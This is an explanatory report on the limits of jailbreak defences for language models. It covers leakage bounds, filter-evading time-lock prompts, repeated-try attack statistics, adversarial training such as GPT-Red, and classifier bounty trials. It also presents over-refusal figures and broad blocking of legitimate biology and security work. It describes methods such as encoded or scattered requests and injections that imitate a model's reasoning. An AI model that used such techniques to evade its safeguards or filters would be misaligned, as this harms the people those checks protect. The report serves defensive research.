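A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put the argument about harmless parts into numbers. They measured how much an attacker learns from a set of answers. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from *p*<sub>before</sub> to *p*<sub>after</sub>, the leak is

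*p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub>/*p*<sub>before</sub>).

A rise from 10% to 90% gives a leak of about 1.98, but another ninefold rise, from 0.1% to 0.9%, gives only 0.02, because the attacker still does not know the answer.

A developer could in principle guarantee that the expected leak from each answer stays below some limit, but small leaks add up. If each answer can leak up to ε, then *k* answers can leak up to *k*ε, and more if the answers depend on one another in certain ways. To protect against someone who asks 100 questions, the developer has to make the limit on each answer 100 times stricter.

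One way to enforce the limit is to return blank answers at random. Suppose the developer will tolerate a total leak of 1 across 100 questions, so that each answer can leak 0.01 on average. If a full answer could leak as much as 0.1, the system can give the real answer only one time in ten. Honest users who ask about the same subject also get a blank nine times in ten, because the system cannot tell them apart from attackers.

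Glukhov and colleagues proved a more general version of this trade-off, in which how much an honest user loses depends on how closely their question resembles a forbidden one. The loss may be small for someone asking about an unrelated subject but large for a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 causes a similar loss, but the company did not derive the margin from this theory, and the theory's guarantee does not apply to it.

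### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Classifiers are usually smaller than the models they protect and use less computing power, since running a second full-sized model on every message would be expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate all harmful prompts from innocent ones.

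The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little time to create but a long time to solve. In the version that Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver has to calculate

*r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, and *n* is the product of two large secret primes. The solver squares *r*, takes the remainder, squares the result and so on, *t* times in all. Extra computers do not help because each step needs the result of the one before.

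The puzzle's creator knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 33, the ordinary method takes ten squarings and ends at 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 4, and 2<sup>4</sup> is 16, the same answer. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is known to be able to factor *n* in a reasonable time.

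In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful instruction inside an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. Any filter that runs much faster than the model lacks the time to solve it and cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The result assumes that repeated squaring has no general shortcut for someone who does not know the primes. Nobody has proved this. As of December 2026, no published method breaks the assumption on an ordinary computer, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break it by finding the primes. Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on Learning With Errors, a problem about mathematical lattices that cryptographers think may resist quantum computers.

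Ball and colleagues also proved a version of the result that does not rely on time-lock puzzles. In this version, the attacker and the model share a secret key. Hiding a single harmful prompt this way requires no unproved assumption. Hiding many with a short key requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But the model has to cooperate with the attacker, which is a much stronger condition than a weakness in its training.

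The main theorem is similarly limited. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, which they acknowledge is contrived behaviour. They proved that such a model can exist, but did not show that any commercial chatbot resembles it. They defend the result by citing a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that handle digital money. People had dismissed the flaw as a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

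A more ordinary form of the same gap occurs in practice. GPT-4's refusal training missed Wei and colleagues' encoded requests, and a small classifier could miss a request in a format that only the main model can decode. The developer can fix each such case by improving the classifier, but the theorem describes a case that no fast classifier could handle.

Ball and colleagues also considered filters applied to the model's answers. They proved that there can be a model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a business plan with hidden discriminatory effects, for example, than to a plain recipe for a known explosive.

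All these filters work from outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot provide safety and that judgement has to be part of the model. Their proofs do not cover monitors that read a model's activations.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combine the two kinds of limit, arguing that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and that a filter with limited computing power will miss some of those that remain. They tested filters on several open-weight and commercial models. As they gave the filters more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero.

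The experiment is weak evidence that the rate of harmful answers has a permanent floor. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful answers by searching for keywords, and several of their filters relied on similar rules. A keyword search can misclassify harmless answers that contain a keyword, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been harmless. A better filter might also have lowered the rate further.

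### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker may not need a clever prompt if a harmful answer keeps even a small probability. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail many times and then succeed. If *p* is again the chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each try has a probability *p* of 0.1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 1,000 tries and 99% after 5,000. A model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 therefore offers little protection against a program that can keep sending prompts.

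Reducing *p* helps more than reducing α does in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. If training makes *p* a thousand times smaller, an attacker who relies on luck needs a thousand times as many tries. If it makes α a thousand times smaller, an attacker who can steer the mixture needs only ten more sentences in the example. How much training protects a model therefore depends largely on whether attackers can learn what shifts its behavior or have to guess.

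Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama models, using 159 harmful requests. The formula described the results for each individual request fairly well. The average success rate over all the requests usually rose much more slowly, because a few requests had a very low chance of success and kept failing long after the others had succeeded.

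Suppose, for example, that half the requests have a 1% chance of success per try and the other half 0.001%, for an average of about 0.5%. With that average, the formula predicts success on 99% of requests after 1,000 tries each. But the attacker would unlock nearly all of the easier half and about 1% of the harder half, or just over 50% in total.

Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request succeeded against it within the number of tries allowed, so no very hard requests held the average down, and its curve rose faster than the others.

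Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this spread to make forecasts. They assumed that tries at the same request are independent and that the chances of success across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Their preferred forecast is

success after *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>*b*</sup>,

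where *b* comes from the fitted distribution and is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. If an attack unlocks 60% of requests in 100 tries and *b* is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. Treating all requests as equally hard would give more than 99.9%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the results of 1,000 tries. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that comparing attacks by their first try can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

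Forecasts further ahead are less reliable. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the share of requests still locked shrinks by the same factor each time the number of tries grows tenfold. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 tries per request on small open-weight models and found that this factor kept growing. When he fitted both methods to the first 100 tries, his model's predictions of the share still locked were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. He also found that repeating the same prompt brings diminishing returns.

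Most of Biroli's attempts added random noise to the numbers inside the model that represent the prompt, which a user of a commercial chatbot cannot do. The success rates also depended heavily on which judge scored the answers. When people checked a sample of answers from one model, they agreed with his main AI judge on only 14% of those it had flagged as harmful. The curve kept its shape under a stricter judge, but the success rates are not a reliable measure of real danger.

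### From a prompt that exists to one an attacker can afford

A four-digit bank PIN has 10,000 possible values, so some sequence of guesses is certain to find it. Cash machines are still reasonably safe because a thief typically gets three guesses, which gives a 0.03% chance of finding a random PIN. The arithmetic of repeated tries and the theorems about mixtures and filters don't account for this kind of limit.

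Developers can apply similar limits. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed try has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance of success before the account is closed is

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*),

where *d* is the chance of closure after a failure. That comes to about 9%, whereas an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually succeed. If *d* is 10%, the chance falls to about 1%. These figures are only illustrative, and an attacker can open new accounts, but each one costs time and money and may leave a trail.

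An attacker who needs several narrow jailbreaks has an even lower chance of finishing with one account. With two jailbreaks, the chance drops from 9% to below 1%.

One reading of the mathematics is that perfect resistance to jailbreaking is impossible, although no theorem proves this for every conceivable system. The proofs do rule out several ways to achieve it. Making bad behaviour rare is not enough if Wolf and colleagues' conditions hold, and a fast outer filter cannot be perfect for every model. Xu and colleagues add that attackers have the easier task because they need to find only one way through. On this reading, nobody should build a system whose safety depends on a chatbot never giving a harmful answer.

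The other reading is that the impossibility of blocking every jailbreak matters little if finding one costs enough. The theorems apply equally to weak and strong models, yet FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5 for about $58 and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 at more than 200 times that price. Xu and colleagues note that attacks designed by people tend to reuse the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect, while more advanced automated attacks are expensive to run on a large scale.

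The second reading is more useful for comparing products, because developers can make jailbreaks harder to find even if they cannot make them impossible. It is less reassuring about harms so severe that one success would be too many, since a wealthy or patient attacker may be willing to spend the money or time needed. The difficulty also applies mainly to the first person who finds a technique, since others can copy a published one with almost no effort.

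## Trials of training that makes models harder to break

Developers can make jailbreaks harder to find by changing how they train the model. Xu and colleagues note that retraining is expensive at the start but adds very little to the cost of each answer. Developers have to repeat it for every new model.

Since 2024, OpenAI has published work on four training methods meant to make models harder to jailbreak, each aimed at a different weakness in ordinary refusal training. It ran nearly all of the tests itself, on its own models.

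### Reasoning about the rules before answering

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rules from the scores its answers receive. It also has to respond at once, with no time to work out what a confusing request means. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to fix both problems by teaching the model the text of the company's safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers.

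OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It gives the model a safety-related request and the relevant rules, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model that can read the rules filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples. The reasoning in these examples still refers to the rules, so the model learns to recall them unaided. In a final stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a judge with access to the rules scores new answers.

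In an example OpenAI published, its o1 model receives a harmful request written in a simple code. The model decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. In earlier experiments by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered about a third of the encoded requests.

The StrongReject benchmark measures a model's safety against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.37 and o1 scored 0.87, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that does not reason before answering, scored only 0.34, so size alone did not help. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 0.97 on a set of jailbreaks from human red-teamers, which was too easy to show any difference between them.

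The newer model, o1, refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, so the improvement did not come from refusing more of everything. On harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program, the refusal rate fell from 11% for GPT-4o to 8% for o1. On another set, it fell from 29% to 21%.

These comparisons cannot show how much of the gain came from learning the rules, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in other ways. An outside attempt to reproduce the method was less successful. *STAIR* (2025) applied it to open-weight reasoning models, which then resisted jailbreaks less well than a model trained with the paper's own, competing method. The paper mentions, as a possible reason, that the attempt left out the reinforcement learning stage.

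Mowshowitz objected in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed for models that do not reason about rules. He expected attackers to develop new ones that target the reasoning itself. OpenAI later found such an attack, in which text from outside the model imitates its reasoning. It succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which was released almost a year after o1.

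### Answering the safe part of a request

A model that decides whether to refuse by judging the user's intent can be misled by a user who hides it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

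Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. The model can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. During reinforcement learning each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A complete answer with dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, which gives 0.1. A general explanation with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.6, so training favours it over both.

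Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe as the other version on harmless and openly malicious requests overall, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think those extra failures were probably minor.

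Human reviewers compared answers from the safe-completion and refusal-trained versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which was which. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-trained answers as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

Failures also became less serious. On biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Those two models differ in many respects, but results for the matched pair shifted in the same direction.

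The method does not seem to make models worse for harmless users. The safe-completion version scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless requests, though Yuan and colleagues did not report a separate refusal rate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on this kind of training, in which models learn to give safe, informative answers instead of bare refusals.

None of this directly tested resistance to a determined jailbreaker. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, and nobody revised them after seeing the model's answers. The researchers also graded each answer separately, so they would not have noticed if a user could combine harmless-looking partial answers, the kind of leak that Glukhov and colleagues analysed.

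### Ranking instructions by who wrote them

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed giving language models an order of authority, so that when instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the more trusted source. Operating systems use a similar order to prevent ordinary programs from changing protected files without permission.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) ranks system messages above messages from the developer who builds a product on the model, and developer messages above those from the user. OpenAI collected examples in which these messages contradicted one another and trained o1 to follow the higher-ranking one. It then tested whether o1 still followed higher-ranking instructions when a lower-ranking message was meant to override them.

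| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the developer when the user contradicts it | 68% | 78% |
| Maths tutor withholds the answer, as a system message requires | 33% | 95% |
| Maths tutor withholds the answer, as a developer message requires | 58% | 92% |
| Keeps a password from the user | 85% | 100% |
| Keeps a forbidden phrase from the user | 74% | 91% |
| Keeps a forbidden phrase from the developer | 82% | 70% |

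The last score fell, and OpenAI did not explain why. o1's reasoning probably accounts for part of the improvement in the other scores. GPT-4.5, which was also trained to rank system messages above user messages but does not reason before answering, scored 77% on the tutor test with a system message, between GPT-4o and o1.

OpenAI did not separately measure whether this training made o1 refuse harmless requests. The model's refusal rates for such requests reflect all of its training.

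Training a model to rank instructions helps against jailbreaks meant to cancel a rule in the system prompt. It does less against a disguised harmful request, because the model still has to detect the harm before it can apply any rule. The ranking is also a learned tendency, like refusal. GPT-5.1 had this training and was still jailbroken by text that imitated its own reasoning.

### Training against an automated attacker

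In adversarial training, the developer collects prompts that break the model, adds them to its training and rewards it for resisting them. But people can write only so many attacks, and the model may learn to resist those patterns while staying vulnerable to others.

OpenAI therefore trained a model to produce the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest safety training run any developer had documented.

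The attacker and several defending models learn together. In a typical round:

1. A program chooses a task, such as answering a question with a web search, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing private data. It tries out drafts on the defender and sees how the defender responds.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it changes something that a real attacker could not reach.
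4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task.
5. Both models update on the result, and the next round begins.

The defender can't get a full score by refusing everything, because it also has to finish its task. Using several defenders also matters, because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. When the attacker faced nine, it learned to probe each for its own weaknesses, and an attack that beat one defender often failed against another.

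Most of this work concerns prompt injection. The training also included jailbreaks, with a judge scoring how close each answer came to the most harmful one possible. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has so far been trained less on jailbreaks.

OpenAI also used prompt injection to compare GPT-Red with people. It recreated scenarios from a 2025 competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-Red's lead is partly due to its ability to test drafts of an attack. When ordinary GPT-5.5 had a single attempt, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could query the target repeatedly, though still worse than GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

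GPT-Red also worked against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, it got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user rather than a third party, succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 0.05% of attempts.

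That last figure is for attacks similar to those GPT-5.6 was trained on. Wallace and colleagues also left the strongest attacks and some entire types of task, including coding, out of the training to test whether the resistance carried over. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red attacked it in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

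OpenAI says the training left the model's general abilities intact and did not make it refuse legitimate requests by default. The company tested for such refusals but published no figures, so outsiders cannot judge whether the training made them more common.

The gains do not appear to have spread to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which automated attackers adapt over several turns of conversation, with the outer safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still revising the test and calls the results directional, but they are consistent with the model's training, for which GPT-Red supplied prompt injections.

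### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A fixed test replays attacks prepared in advance, while an adaptive test lets the attacker revise them as the model responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A high score on a fixed list of attacks may show only that the model has learned to recognise familiar patterns, because developers train against the same ones. The attack that imitates a model's reasoning was new when GPT-Red found it, so no earlier list would have revealed how vulnerable GPT-5.1 was to it.

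Feedback also makes each attempt more effective. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of queries and compared separate attempts with sequential ones, in which the attacker saw each result before trying again. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

Models also have different weak points, so a set of prompts collected from one model's failures can make another model look safer than it is. OpenAI built one set of difficult prompts by attacking o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On that set, o3-mini gave safe answers 26% of the time, the older GPT-4o 50%, and o1 63%. The test was easier for the other two models because OpenAI hadn't chosen the prompts by attacking them.

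Fixed and adaptive attacks gave very different results on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak for it. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, who adapt their attacks, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing that OpenAI describes, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

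The institute's testers had information that a criminal would lack. They could read the exact policy wording and the monitoring system's reasoning, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The two groups also used different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

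### Why developers no longer rely on training alone

Newer models do refuse more of the jailbreaks that developers test, as GPT-6 Astra did on OpenAI's cybersecurity set, although that comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Progress is less steady on biology, where OpenAI has published results for several models without their outer safeguards:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
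|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers to dual-use requests | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI almost eliminated unnecessary refusals on this test, while the model became slightly less safe on the other two tests. This is a good trade-off for biologists, who would otherwise have almost a third of their legitimate requests refused. It would be hard to defend if there were no safeguards beyond the model itself, since about one in 18 answers to the most dangerous requests was still unsafe.

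OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks shows how much it now depends on safeguards outside the model. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks and tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking by the outer safeguards turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the model's own refusals offered little protection on these tasks. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after OpenAI made further fixes it succeeded on none. That last result applies only to this attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

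The outer safeguards can also hide a failure of training, as they did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. OpenAI now describes safety training as one of several layers. For biology, it trains the model separately from the classifiers, so that a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

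## Trials of filters and monitoring around the model

Anthropic has published two detailed trials of the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude, in papers from January 2025 and January 2026. Both report how well the classifiers resisted attacks, how many ordinary requests they blocked and how much computing power they used.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of the content to allow and block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals but blocks help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals.

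A version of Claude without refusal training then wrote the training examples, which were requests in every category on the list with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers made more examples by translating and rephrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also mixed in ordinary requests from contractors so that the classifiers would block fewer harmless requests. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

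The system had two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After each token the model generated, the second classifier estimated how likely the finished answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate crossed a threshold. Because this check ran during generation, users could watch the answer appear instead of waiting for a check at the end.

### Two contests with prize money

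Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win the full prize, a participant had to use one technique to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The researchers estimate that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on their attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted met the standard.

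In one report that had seemed to show the classifier failing, the fault was in the surrounding program. A software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more selective version with a longer list of allowed content. In a test on thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase.

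The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on a version that refused almost half of all requests. The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from a different version, which people had not attacked.

A public trial in February 2025 went less well. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a protected Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

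Participants had some help that a criminal would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally fix a weakness once it noticed one. But a hostile government could spend far more than the $55,000 Anthropic paid out.

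Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of prompts from the first contest to see which layer stopped them. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, because participants had often changed the question so much that the answer was of little use. Almost all the protection against these prompts came from the classifiers outside the model. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, while the prompt classifier lowered it to 2% and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

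Even a leaky filter can obstruct a project that takes many steps. The best participant in the first contest got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is

0.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.6%.

This calculation simplifies one in the paper and assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who can fill some gaps from a textbook would do better.

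### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exposed a flaw in the design during further testing. Attackers scattered a request in pieces through a long harmless text, or had the model answer in a private code. A classifier that saw only the answer might classify it as a harmless passage about cooking, when the prompt had established that the ingredients stood for something else.

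These disguises made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the prompt. It needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer. People tested the exchange classifier and two systems that followed from it by trying to get answers to eight weapons questions. In the table, a weakness is serious if an attack got at least half the normal detail on more than five of the eight questions.

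| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Check on internal activity, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

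### A cheap check on every exchange

The savings in the last two rows come from checking exchanges in two stages. A first check that uses little computing power screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better classifier. It's acceptable for the first check to flag many harmless exchanges, because a false alarm uses some extra computing power but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

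In the final system the first check is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the model's activations. At each token the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* holds a learned weight for each of them, *b* is a constant and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training, so that one alarming word would not condemn a harmless answer.

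A probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores:

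final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A positive score suggests harm and a negative one suggests safety. Suppose the probe gives an exchange 2 and the more thorough classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer would continue.

The system flagged 0.05% of traffic in that trial. Attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak.

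Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation and an 87% drop in the refusal rate. The 87% figure compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. The first-generation system in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop from that system is about a third.

The evidence that the final system resists attacks better is weaker than the evidence that it needs less computing power. If it had been as vulnerable as the first system, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The "no universal jailbreak" result also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK institute's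 automated attack also beat the strongest classifiers of early 2026.

There is dispute over whether a probe counts as a separate layer of defence. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argued in his interview with Cognitive Revolution that probes make a developer's defences less independent, because an attacker who can alter the model's activations might defeat its refusals and the probe at once. This matters because two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

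Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. Gleave was worried about a different pair, the probe and the model it reads, which might fail together. Both could be right, which would be a good reason to keep the separate classifier.

### What a 1% error rate does to a million requests

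Even a filter that wrongly refuses well below 1% of harmless requests can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rarer still. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

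In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

*ht* / (*ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*),

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests the classifier catches and *f* the false-positive rate. The next table keeps *h* at 0.01% and *t* at 95% and changes only *f*, using rates close to those in the trials.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
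|---|---|---|
| 44% | About 440,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | About 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 16% |

Catching more attacks usually means blocking more harmless requests. If raising the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1% let the classifier catch 99 harmful requests instead of 95, the developer would block almost 2,400 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Many people would accept that to prevent help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but few would accept it to prevent insults.

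The volume of alerts also limits what staff can do with them. Reviewing the 10,094 blocks in the 1% case would take about 840 hours at five minutes each.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic creates its safety margin by deliberately having its classifiers block requests at a low score. For cybersecurity, it uses four categories of request to decide what should fall inside the margin. The table gives the examples and reasons it published in July 2026.

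| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reasoning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Normal professional work, but harmful without authorisation | Block until there are better checks on who is asking |
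| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Mostly defensive | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, teaching | Little chance of abuse | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The two dual-use categories are especially hard for a classifier to tell apart. A request to look for flaws in a program is low-risk if other tools could find them and high-risk if only Fable 5 could, and nobody knows which until the search is over. A wide margin avoids the need to distinguish them by blocking many requests of both kinds.

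The margin grew after launch, when Anthropic responded to the June export order by adding a classifier that flagged routine coding more often. The margin shrank with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

Part of that reduction comes from the looser rule on searching for vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling attackers from defenders.

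### The blocked biology questions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, a switch the company calls a fallback. Gleave, whose question about brewing sake was sent to the weaker model, called such broad filtering "quite annoying to users, including me".

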